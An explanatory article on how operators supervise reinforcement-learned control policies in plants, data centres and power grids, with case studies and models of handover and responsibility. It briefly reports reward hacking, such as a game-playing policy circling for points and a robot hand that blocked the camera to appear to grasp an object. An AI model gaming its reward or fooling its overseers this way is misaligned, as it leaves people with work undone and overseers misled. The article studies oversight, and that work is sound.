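# Human oversight of learned control policies and the operator's responsibility

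## What a learned control policy is, and what it means to oversee one

A control policy is a rule that maps a machine's sensor readings to its next control action. A household thermostat follows a simple one when it switches the boiler on below 19 degrees. For most of the history of automatic control, an engineer worked out the rule and wrote it down. A learned control policy is instead produced by training, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to more reward. Such policies have optimised data centres and controlled the plasma in fusion reactors, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues recount in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), and one has run part of a working chemical plant.

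A learned control policy usually needs an operator, a person who supervises it while it runs and may step in. The designer trained the policy and built its interface and safeguards. The deployer is the organisation that put the policy into use and pays the operator.

### A policy for a distillation column

In a hypothetical plant, a learned policy controls a distillation column, a tall steel vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Steam heats the liquid at the base. The lighter component rises as vapour and leaves at the top, while the heavier one drains from the bottom. Too much liquid floods the column, too little lets the heater run dry, and too much heat drives up the pressure. The policy sets the drain valve and the steam valve once a minute. One operator watches from a control room and can press a button that hands the column to a simpler, well-understood fallback controller.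 As a further safeguard, a spring-loaded relief valve opens by itself when the pressure passes a fixed limit.

The state is what the policy receives each minute: level, temperature, pressure, feed rate and the last few valve positions. The action is the pair of valve positions it sends out. The policy is the function from one to the other, $u = \pi(x)$ in the notation of Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, for whom "policy" is simply another name for a feedback controller. The reward is a number that scores the result. For the invented column it might be

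$$\text{reward}_t = -|L_t - L^*| - |T_t - T^*| - c\,S_t$$

where $L$ and $T$ are the level and temperature, the starred letters are their targets, $S$ is the steam used and $c$ sets how much steam matters. The best possible score is close to zero, and every deviation costs something.

Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control*, trained a policy on a simulated column much like this one. The reward depended only on how far the two products were from their targets. The program maximises a discounted sum of future rewards, $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$. With the value they used for the column, $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward twenty steps ahead counts about 36 per cent as much as the same reward now. One neural network, the actor, is the policy itself. A second, the critic, estimates the long-run reward from taking an action in a given state. During training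 the program adds random noise to the actor's choices, records what follows, corrects the critic using the rewards received, and shifts the actor towards actions that the critic rates higher. After 5,000 simulated episodes the policy could bring both products to target within 75 minutes from various starting points.

### Why a learned policy is hard to supervise

The standard industrial controller, called PID, computes each action from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Three numbers determine its behaviour. An operator who sees that a tank's level is above target knows that the drain valve should open, and roughly how far. Gu (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, finds that such controllers are often inadequate for processes with many interacting inputs, which is the reason to learn a policy. Yet Gu's design still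 uses a PID controller to control the process, and uses learning only to find good settings for it.

No comparable description exists for the learned column policy. Spielberg and colleagues gave their actor two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, with 120,000 connections between them, none of which corresponds to anything an engineer could check against a plant manual. According to Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, the evidence for a learned policy's behaviour is in its weights, and people can audit it only after the fact, at best. Most operators would also struggle to understand the inner workings of some advanced conventional methods, such as model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. But model predictive control includes the plant's limits as explicit constraints in that problem, whereas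 reinforcement learning typically represents them as penalties in the reward. Schoellig and colleagues list the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the plant, as "none intrinsic". A designer can add guarantees from outside, for instance with a shield, which is software that checks each action and blocks or replaces unsafe ones, but it covers only the limits that somebody thought to write down.

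Rewards also leave things out. The best-known case, which Dharna and colleagues retell, is a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. The designers rewarded the in-game score and assumed that a high score meant finishing the race. The trained policy found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. The same problem can arise in control tasks in less obvious forms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone rewarded for coverage, which may hover near its users while its battery drains dangerously. In a simulated motorway merge in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the reward favours the mean speed of all vehicles, which can stay high while a few cars on the slip road stand still.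 The invented column's reward has no term for pressure. A policy that holds level and temperature exactly while running just under the relief valve's limit could earn as much reward as one that keeps a wide margin, and the two would look alike on a screen showing only level and temperature.

A person can sometimes see what the reward formula missed, but can judge only what the view makes visible. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and their judgements supplied the reward. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The column operator has the same limit but is in a better position, since nothing in the column's training rewards looking good to the operator.

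A policy may also meet conditions that its training never covered. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "out of distribution" for any mismatch between training and deployment conditions, whether in the starting states, the observations, the dynamics or the reward. For the column, that could mean a cold start, a drifting level sensor, or a heater so fouled that the same steam delivers half the heat. Spielberg and colleagues tested something close to the fouled heater on a simulated paper machine. Once the policy had settled, they suddenly doubled the machine's response to steam. The policy was no longer valid, and the paper's moisture drifted off target. The controller recovered after about 400 seconds because it could resume learning. A deployer can freeze the weights and lose this ability to recover, or let learning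 continue and have the operator supervise a policy that changes while they are on duty.

Learned policies sometimes do better than fixed rules in unfamiliar conditions and sometimes worse. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, trained policies to add and remove computing capacity under one pattern of demand, then tested them on five others. On bursty demand, a well-tuned fixed rule broke its service limits 30 times per test, and a policy trained with PPO, a common algorithm, about 14 times. On a sudden spike, the rule broke them 15 times and the PPO policy 19. The variation between repetitions should worry a supervisor more. The rule's count was the same in all five repetitions, while the PPO count for the spike had a standard deviation of 17.8, nearly as large as its mean. Retraining from a different random start in effect produces a different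 controller, and experience with the old one may not transfer. Five repetitions are few, however, and results from managing computing capacity may not apply to a chemical plant.

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) say in *DEPLOY-RL* that policies that beat classical controllers in simulation seldom reach production in safety-critical processes, partly because there is no principled test of when a policy is safe to deploy. Their method scores a trained policy on how often it breaks limits, how bad its worst runs are and how long it takes to recover. It concentrates simulated trials near the boundary between passing and failing, then returns one of three verdicts: deploy, do not deploy, or abstain and leave the plant to the fallback controller. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical process, 4.4 per cent of the policies it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best rival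 method. Its statistical guarantee holds only for the mix of operating conditions specified in advance.

### Approving and watching

Engineers call the column operator's job supervisory control. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) adopt a definition in which the human sets high-level goals, monitors the system and intervenes only if necessary. The operator enters targets for level and temperature, and the policy adjusts the valves.

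How much that leaves for the operator to do depends on what else the designer automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), the framework most engineers start from, splits a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function separately and to a different degree. The column policy could recommend valve positions and leave the operator to set them by hand, which automates everything except the last step. Or it could set the valves itself while the operator walks out to read a glass gauge on the vessel, which leaves some of the information-gathering to the operator. Reading the gauge may contribute more to oversight than setting the valves, because an operator who formally makes every choice, but relies on readings and a diagnosis from the same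 system, has no independent ground for refusing.

People often use "human in the loop" for two different arrangements. In one, the policy proposes actions and nothing happens until the operator approves. In the other, sometimes called "on the loop", the policy acts while the operator watches and can stop it. They differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator steps away, control of the column halts under the first arrangement, which may itself be dangerous, while every action goes through under the second.

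Approval can be a weaker check than it sounds, because on a column that acts once a minute the operator must give 480 approvals in an eight-hour shift, almost all of them for reasonable-looking valve positions. Rosenthal, who studied a simulated column where a language model rather than a reinforcement-learned policy set the targets, points out that a pair of targets can look reasonable and still prove unsafe a few cycles later. Before letting a proposal through, a program in that study simulated the next 30 minutes and checked the result against nine limits, which no person does by eye. Watching removes the need for 480 approvals, but attention fades over long, uneventful shifts. A deployer can also combine the two, using approval for rare, slow decisions such as a start-up and watching for the minute-by-minute work.

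### Oversight and control

Laws and standards often require "human oversight" without specifying which of these things the term covers. Manheim and Homewood (2025) try to fix this in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* by separating oversight from control. They define control as technical and operational measures taken before or during operation to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the fact or through policy and governance, and it detects failures, remedies them, or creates incentives to prevent future ones. They call the two together supervision.

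On the column, a hard stop on the steam valve is control, and so is the operator's override, which replaces or stops the policy's action. A monthly review of the logs is oversight. The operator's monitoring is harder to classify. Manheim and Homewood class real-time monitoring as active oversight, which prevents harm by triggering control, but they concede that some arrangements blur the distinction. An inspector at the end of a production line can count as oversight of the line or as a control component inside a larger system, depending on where management draws the boundary. The distinction is still useful because, as they conclude, oversight meant to prevent harm needs a means of control. An operator with a perfect display but a broken override button can only record what went wrong.

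Active oversight also requires an operator who understands the system and its outputs well enough to recognise a failure and has time to act before the harm arrives. Some processes are too fast for this, and Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injection in a car engine. For cases where nothing better is available, they suggest multiplying the coverage, detection and remediation rates. Suppose, using invented figures, that the column's display reveals 90 per cent of dangerous faults, the operator notices 80 per cent of those, and 90 per cent of the resulting overrides work in time. The product is about 65 per cent, so about a third of dangerous faults get through even though each rate is at least 80 per cent. Real figures are hard to come by. Manheim and Homewood put the burden of proof on whoever claims that supervision is meaningful, and saying that a human is in the loop does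 not meet it.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the level sensor sticks one night and keeps reporting a normal level while the column fills. The policy therefore leaves the drain valve where it is. The operator's screen draws on the same sensor, so it also shows a normal level. Pressure climbs in the last few minutes, the relief valve opens as it should, and hot liquid comes out where the designers expected vapour, burning a contractor standing below.

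Whether the operator was responsible depends on which of four senses of the word is meant, a long-established distinction in philosophy and law that Douer and Meyer draw on. Role responsibility covers the duties a person has been given and must answer for. The operator had the duty to keep the column within limits, and so was responsible in this sense. Causal responsibility is how much the person's actions affected the outcome. The operator had almost none, because with that screen and those few minutes, the same events would have happened under almost any operator. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise, and most accounts require both influence over the outcome and some understanding of it, which this operator lacked. Liability, the legal duty to pay compensation or bear punishment, follows its own rules. Douer and Meyer warn that the law may hold a person fully responsible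 for an outcome they could not have prevented or barely contributed to. They borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person in that position, who absorbs the blame when the system fails.

Small changes to the story change which kinds of responsibility the operator bears. If the operator has an independent gauge, a clear alarm and twenty minutes to act, but ignores the gauge and alarm and lets the time run out, the operator bears role, causal and moral responsibility. If the operator sees the danger but a site rule forbids the override without a manager's signature, the operator still has the duty to act but lacks the power to fulfil it. Douer and Meyer call this a responsibility-authority double bind. An operator who presses the button on a convincing false alarm, and so hands a healthy column to a fallback controller that upsets it, is causally responsible for the upset but may deserve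 no blame.

*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes four phases in which humans shape a learned system, namely development, learning, evaluation and deployment. The column operator joins at deployment, after other people have chosen the policy's state variables, left pressure out of the reward, judged the tests sufficient and connected the operator's screen to a single sensor.

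A deployer with a limited budget might hope that a vigilant operator makes up for all of that. Manheim and Homewood treat supervision as one mitigation within a wider process of risk management, which has to identify the hazards before anyone can say what the operator is supposed to catch. In a formal risk assessment, engineers list the hazards, estimate their frequency and severity, and compare the remaining risk with a target. Whether human oversight can replace that assessment is a question about the plant, and answering it may not settle which people are accountable to the burned contractor, or the reverse.

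## Deciding what the policy does alone and what the operator directs

A deployer must settle which decisions the operator still makes before it can ask whether the operator will catch the policy's mistakes. The operator can approve the policy's actions or watch it act. The policy can also just advise, while the operator chooses and carries out the action, or it can act within limits and towards goals that the operator sets beforehand and revises as conditions change. An operator who has set the limits usually watches the policy as well.

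*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) studied power grids, railways and air traffic and found no division of tasks that suits them all. The deployer has to choose one for each application, and sometimes for each situation within it. The choice depends mainly on how much time there is, whether anyone can undo the action, and whether the operator has information the policy doesn't receive.

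### Time, reversibility and information

Waiting for an operator's approval takes up part of the time between noticing a problem and suffering its consequences. A power line is congested when it carries more current than it safely can. Operators have between a few minutes and several hours to relieve the congestion, according to *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023). The paper's assistant, built on a reinforcement-learned policy and tested on a simulated grid, finds candidate remedies in under three seconds, which leaves the operator nearly all of that time to judge them. Approval would be useless for a process that goes wrong in two seconds, because the operator would have no time to judge anything.

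A wrong move matters less if the next one can undo it. If the policy on the hypothetical distillation column opens the drain valve slightly too far, it can correct the level a minute later, but nobody can take back off-specification product that has already run into a tank of good product. The operator's approval is therefore worth the time it takes for steps that can't be undone, such as switching tanks. Small reversible moves can still add up to an empty vessel, but a limit on the level guards against that better than approving each move.

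The column operator may also know that a contractor is working under the relief valve, which none of the policy's inputs would show. Where operators often have this kind of knowledge, they should make the choice, or at least be able to tighten the limits. Where they have only the same information as the policy, as with the stuck level sensor, requiring their approval adds little except delay.

The boundary can also depend on which conditions the policy's training covered. *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, describes a plant-control system by the oil company ENEOS Corporation and the software firm Preferred Networks. The system learned from past records rather than by reinforcement, and it sends its settings straight to the plant. The designers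 require it to indicate when conditions lie outside its training range, which would let the operator take over. They also require it to have a low rate of mistaking unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones, because this kind of boundary depends on the software detecting it correctly.

The tests can conflict. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) had operators think aloud in the control room of TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. A day ahead, operators have time to deliberate, but forecasts disagree about where congestion will appear. In real time, the problem is clear, but there is no time to compare remedies. The researchers therefore propose dividing the work differently at each stage. The operator and software would explore several forecasts the day before and settle on a set of plans during the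 day. If a line failed, the operator would confine the search to the affected region and take a single plan. These are design proposals drawn from two sessions, but they show why one fixed setting for the whole control room is likely to be wrong for part of the day.

### The ENEOS Materials plant

The best-documented case of a reinforcement-learned policy directly controlling a chemical process is at a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials owns the plant, which belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* is based on a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager there. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Conventional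 controllers could not do this, partly because rain or snow could change the air temperature suddenly. The company chose this column because it still needed so much manual work, and left unchanged the loops that conventional control already handled well.

The control-equipment maker Yokogawa supplied the algorithm, which it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Work began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the policy in it by trial and error. They then checked the policy against past operating records, looking in particular at the control it proposed for periods when problems had occurred, as Yokogawa (2022) describes in its joint announcement with JSR. Next they fed it live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. If the policy's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was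 unclear, the team went back to training.

For the next six months the policy only advised. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. In March 2021, during this advisory stage, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes recorded that the designers had limited the outputs to a range the equipment could safely tolerate, and that the operator judged from experience whether each value was appropriate. Sakura credits this long review with reducing the risk and helping operators to understand the policy. But when operators rejected a strange recommendation, the review could not show what it would have done to the column or how the policy would have continued from the result.

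Direct control ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments by hand. According to Sakura, the policy ran without a single manual takeover or any off-specification product. In Yokogawa's customer interview *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that several operators telephoned during the trial to ask whether they might stop the AI. Even after months of checking, they were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had the means to stop it but still asked permission. The absence of takeovers may therefore reflect the answers they got or a wish not to spoil the trial, as well as the quality of the control.

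Rule-based limits constrained the policy throughout. The plant's existing alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks that automatically block unsafe operations. Operators could switch the policy off and return to conventional operation, which on this column meant working the two valves by hand. This fallback depends on a skill that operators no longer practise every 15 minutes.

Yokogawa's descriptions of the operator's remaining job differ. The company reported that the operator only needed to monitor, while one of its vice presidents said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* that the operator "did not need to do anything". A deployer that plans staffing around the vice president's description may have nobody watching when monitoring is needed.

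The policy went back into service after a maintenance shutdown and controlled the column for most of the following year, through outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported 40 per cent less steam and correspondingly lower carbon dioxide emissions than under manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not all the steam the plant uses. The comparison is with past operation rather than a parallel column under manual control, so differences in weather, feedstock and output could have affected the result. Sakura said that by 2026 the policy had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

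It is less clear whether the same policy ran all that time. In 2023 Yokogawa said one benefit was that the same model could stay in use after modifications during a routine shutdown. In the later interview, Yokogawa says a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown that followed the trial. The two statements may concern different changes, but operators need to know when they are supervising a new version.

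Nearly all of these figures come from Yokogawa, which sells the system, or from its customer. Yokogawa also sponsored the Control Global article. The ministries published their document independently of Yokogawa, but it describes a design and reports no results. The vice president told Hydrocarbon Processing that the team had verified the model against the Japanese government's reliability guidelines, and added that the industry needs third-party guidelines. Yokogawa says that its manager who proposed the trial and the plant's head of production engineering had both sat on the committee that wrote the government guidelines. No outside party has confirmed the savings or counted how often operators wanted to step in, though this is no reason to doubt the four years of routine operation.

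Yokogawa has since extended its use of the algorithm. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) reports that several coordinated policies now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. An operator who stops one policy there may change the conditions under which the others work, a difficulty that did not arise with the Yokkaichi column.

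### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

Google's data-centre operators asked for their AI cooling system to move from advice to direct control. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By 2018, a successor was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

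Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the software picked the combination that met the safety constraints with the lowest predicted use. Gamble and Gao do not call this reinforcement learning, and their description fits a learned predictor combined with a search better than a learned policy. The operator's problem is much the same either way. A person following the advice by hand would have had to carry out 288 sets of actions a day, one every five minutes.

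Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The software estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those with low confidence. It checked the remaining actions against constraints the operators had defined, and the local control system then checked them against its own. The system was monitored continuously and went to a neutral state if it violated a constraint. The cloud and the site stayed in constant communication, and smooth transfers prevented sudden jumps. Humans could override any AI action, and a set of fixed rules took over whenever an operator left AI control. These operators could therefore leave AI control without having to run the equipment by hand, unlike those at Yokkaichi.

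The system's energy savings per unit of cooling rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew over roughly the same period from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Their graph shows savings and data growing together, but there was no comparison site to rule out other causes. They also confined the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, trading some savings for reliability. The operators no longer approved individual actions, but they still set the limits within which the system acted.

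### One recommendation or several options

The form of a tool's advice affects how freely an operator can disagree with it. If the tool offers only one remedy for a congested line, the operator can accept or reject it. An operator who rejects it must find another remedy alone, perhaps in a hurry, so accepting is easier. The assistant designed by Fuxjäger and colleagues offers a ranked list of remedies, and the operator can test each one in a simulation before confirming a choice.

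GridOptions, a tool used in TenneT's control room, presents evidence for and against a range of plans. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this draws on the operator's expertise and reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on the software. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues explain in *GridOptions Tool* that the software finds its plans by optimisation, so it is not a learned policy. Opening or closing switches inside a substation changes the routes power takes at almost no cost, but there are far too many combinations for a person to explore. The first version covers nine substations in part of the Dutch grid.

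The software calculates the coming day's flows under every permitted arrangement, both in normal operation and with any one element out of service. It then looks for good sequences of arrangements. Two of its five objectives concern the load on the lines, and the other three penalise complicated or frequent switching. Since no single weighting of these objectives is correct, the software draws many sets of weights at random and finds the best plans for each. It groups similar plans and keeps 20 to 30. The operator compares these in a table with a default plan that leaves the switches in their usual positions. The table shows, hour by hour, how heavily the lines would be loaded and how many substations would have to change.

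Quite simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. But operators must understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it, and a new set every day could have overloaded them. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist, which the team would revise about once a month after going through new plans with the operators.

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, senior operators at TenneT. Each operator worked through 11 sub-tasks in the control room with only the researchers present. Four made no mistakes and needed no help. Two asked a question only at the end, about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. Nobody failed a sub-task, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust in AI tools was lower, at 69.

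Three of the eight then used the tool freely on a few larger tasks. They rated its usability at 91.7 out of 100 and its workload at zero. The researchers had chosen two of the three because they did very well in the first round, and picked the third from the weaker performers as a check. The favorable ratings therefore come mostly from people who were already good at using the tool.

The evaluation shows that operators can find and read the options. It included no stressful situations and, as Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, no cases in which the software's options were poor. It also did not compare GridOptions with an accept-or-reject design. The claim that several options help operators judge when to rely on the software is a plausible reason for the design, but it has not been tested.

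### Limits, goals and weights

An operator who no longer chooses individual actions can still direct the policy by setting limits, goals and weights. A limit excludes actions or states outright, such as any level more than 5 percentage points from target. A goal is the state to aim for, such as the target level itself. A weight sets how much of one good thing the policy should give up for another.

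Suppose the invented column has three possible settings for its steam and drain valves. Each setting has a predicted deviation from the target level, in percentage points, and a predicted steam use, in arbitrary units. Its score is the column's reward without the temperature term, $-\text{deviation} - c \times \text{steam}$. The setting with the highest score is chosen.

| Setting | Level deviation | Steam used | Score at $c = 0.5$ | Score at $c = 1$ |
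|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steady steam | 1 | 10 | −6 | −11 |
| B: mostly waste heat | 4 | 6 | −7 | −10 |
| C: a mixture | 3 | 7.5 | −6.75 | −10.5 |

At $c = 0.5$ the best choice is A, which holds the level closely but uses more steam. Doubling $c$, the weight on energy, makes B the best choice, with four times the deviation and 40 per cent less steam. The best choice changes at $c = 0.75$, where the four units of steam saved exactly offset the three extra points of deviation. An operator who raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 would therefore see no change, but would see a large one on raising it further to 0.8.

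No weight selects C, because either A or B always scores higher. If the operator forbids deviations above 3.5 points, B is excluded, and at $c = 1$ the best remaining choice is C. A limit can therefore produce a compromise that no weight would. A limit also holds however much steam could be saved, whereas with a weight alone a large enough saving can justify any deviation, so safety boundaries should be set as limits.

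In reinforcement learning, the weight $c$ is normally part of the reward, so it has already shaped the policy before the operator uses it. Entering a new value of $c$ on the control screen has no effect unless the designer trained the policy to take the weight as an input or left the choice outside the policy.

Fuxjäger and colleagues took the second route. Their learned policy proposes switching actions, and a separate optimiser proposes redispatch, the expensive step of having power stations change their output. A preference between 0 and 1 shifts the choice from redispatch towards switching. They tried five values on about 245 congested days on a simulated grid. In the results below, congestion is given as a percentage of what would occur if nobody acted, switching as a percentage of the switching-only result, and redispatch as a percentage of the redispatch-only result.

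| Preference for switching | Remaining congestion | Switching | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 2.8 | 95.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 56.6 | 20.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.37 | 84.6 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 5.20 | 100 | 0 |

Moving the preference from 0 to 0.25 hardly changes the plan, but moving it from 0.25 to 0.5 removes most of the redispatch. Moving it from 0.75 to 1 saves little more redispatch and leaves 14 times as much congestion. An operator could not guess these effects from a slider alone, and needs to see the predicted consequences of each position. GridOptions avoids this problem by computing plans for many weightings and letting its users choose among the results.

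How well an operator can direct the policy also depends on the accuracy of the forecast. When Fuxjäger and colleagues fixed the switching plans and then changed the wind in the simulation, more than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a few left the lines far more overloaded than doing nothing would have. An operator who doubts the forecast has good reason to rule out such fragile actions beforehand, even if they score best under the weights.

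### When to hand over and when to take back

A deployer can change the division of control between policy and operator over time. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor who switches a project between a human-directed mode, which is reliable but expensive, and an autonomous one. The model was designed with AI coding agents in mind, but the trade-off is the same for plants and grids.

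Their central assumption is that incidents cluster. In simplified form, with one type of incident, the expected rate at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_t = \mu + \sum_{s<t} \phi(t-s)$$

where $\mu$ is a constant background rate, the sum runs over past incidents at times $s$, and $\phi$ is the extra risk each one adds, which fades with time. To put invented numbers on the column, let the background rate be 0.1 incidents an hour, and let each incident add 0.4, halving every hour. Just after two incidents in quick succession the rate is 0.9 an hour. Three quiet hours later it has fallen to 0.2, and handing control back looks reasonable again, even though the sensor readings may have been normal throughout.

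In the model, a person weakens this after-effect by checking the work, but checking costs money, and so does every handover. A program learns by reinforcement how hard to check and how urgently to switch. Starting from autonomous control in simulation, it scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for never taking control back. Starting from human control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for never delegating. A version without the fading memory of incidents scored −97.2 from human control, which was worse than leaving the person in charge throughout.

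The right amount of human control varied widely with the assumptions. When the system started in autonomous mode, the person held control for 0.9 per cent of the time if incidents had half the baseline after-effect, 46.4 per cent at the baseline and 73.6 per cent at one and a half times it. Raising the fixed cost of human operation from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline cut the person's share from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent. A deployer would have to estimate these quantities for its own plant before using the results to decide how much control to give the operator. Yan and colleagues found that incident history improved predictions in two sets of records from AI agents, but they built the benefit of human checking into their simulator as an assumption.

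When the penalty for each handover was higher, whichever mode had control at the start tended to keep it. A plant where handovers are slow or disruptive may therefore keep its initial arrangement whether or not the risk still justifies it.

The model also assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. It sets only the rate of switching, not when each switch happens. At two switches an hour, the chance that control has passed within 15 minutes is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or about 39 per cent. That may be enough for planning how to share out a week's work. Yan and colleagues exclude emergencies, in which the operator needs an override that acts at once.

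## Showing the operator what the policy is doing and when to step in

An operator with an override still has to notice when to use it. On the hypothetical distillation column, the valves move every minute and weeks may pass without a fault, so what the operator notices depends mostly on what the screen shows and when it alerts them.

### What the screen has to convey

The operator needs to see the column's present state, preferably from an instrument that the policy doesn't use, so that one stuck sensor can't give both a false reading. The operator also needs to know what the policy is about to do. This is hard to show because the policy produces one action for the present state and stores no plan. To display the valve positions for the next ten minutes, the software has to run the policy on a simulator of the column, and the forecast is only as accurate as that simulator. The same run also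 predicts the effect of the actions. Most operators could judge a curve of the pressure rising towards the relief valve's limit, but few could judge "steam valve to 62 per cent" on its own.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes software that recommends remedies for congestion to a power grid dispatcher, who monitors the grid at five-minute intervals. Each recommendation comes with its predicted effect and the software's confidence in it. The dispatcher can accept it, ask for an explanation, or use a simulator to look for another remedy.

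A forecast is more useful if it shows how long the operator has to decide. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues use the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If the column's pressure will reach the limit in 12 minutes and the fallback controller needs 5 minutes to bring it down, the operator has 7 minutes to decide.

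Finally, the screen should show how far the situation lies from the policy's training. The simplest check compares each reading with the range that occurred in training, but it misses strange combinations of ordinary values, such as a high feed rate with very little steam. AINETUS's *Forecast RL Agent Failure*, a software tool for power grids, takes a different approach. A second neural network learns to imitate the policy. For each of the $K$ possible actions it outputs a number $\alpha_i$, which grows with the evidence for that action, and the unfamiliarity of the situation is

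$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

With four actions and no evidence for any of them, every $\alpha_i$ is 1 and $u$ is 1. If one $\alpha_i$ rises to 17 while the others stay at 1, the sum is 20 and $u$ falls to 0.2. But $u$ measures the imitator's uncertainty, so it can be low in a familiar state even if that state is dangerous or the policy behaves badly there.

Adding all of this to a control room may make oversight harder. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes grid operators who already supervise dozens of screens. It proposes "hypervision", a single interface that ranks the operator's tasks by priority and shows only the information each task needs. The paper also warns that persuasive recommendations can erode operators' expertise, and argues that operators should keep solving some problems by hand.

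### Explaining a learned policy

Mussi and colleagues distinguish explanations of why a system acted from displays of its current status. Operators need the status continuously, but they can study explanations before a shift to learn what the policy usually does and where it is weak.

One way to teach this is to show operators a summary of revealing episodes. A random sample of the column's operation would mostly show a steady level, so the designer can instead select moments when the choice of action mattered, such as those where the critic, the network that estimates long-run reward, rates the best action far above the worst. In ten minutes, the operator might watch the policy recover from a near-flood, a sudden drop in feed and a cold start. However, a summary that showed only successful recoveries would teach operators to expect success.

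In another method, the designer trains a separate critic for each term in the column's reward, so the screen can show each action's predicted score on each term. Suppose that closing the steam valve slightly has predicted long-run scores of −3 for level, −2 for temperature and −5 for steam, a total of −10. Leaving the valve alone has scores of −2, −1 and −9, a total of −12. The policy closes the valve slightly, and the operator can see that this saves steam but makes level and temperature control less accurate. On a day when product quality matters more than steam, the operator has a reason to object. But this display would also leave out pressure, because the column's reward has no term for it.

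Simulation can also show what would have changed a policy's decision. Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024), in *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*, tried this on agents that had learned to play Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. (In this literature, an agent is the program that acts, and it contains the policy.) In one scene, the agent moved right to avoid an obstacle on its left. The software searched for small changes to the picture that would alter this decision. It shifted the obstacle to the right to make the agent go left, and removed the obstacle to make the agent go straight ahead, so the obstacle had evidently driven the original decision.

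A companion tool generates different pictures that the agent treats as the same situation. Features that appear in all of them probably affect the agent's decisions. In the published example, these were the obstacle and two enemy ships. For the column, if the policy treated states with very different pressures as the same, that would show that it was not using pressure, which the designer would want to know before the operator did.

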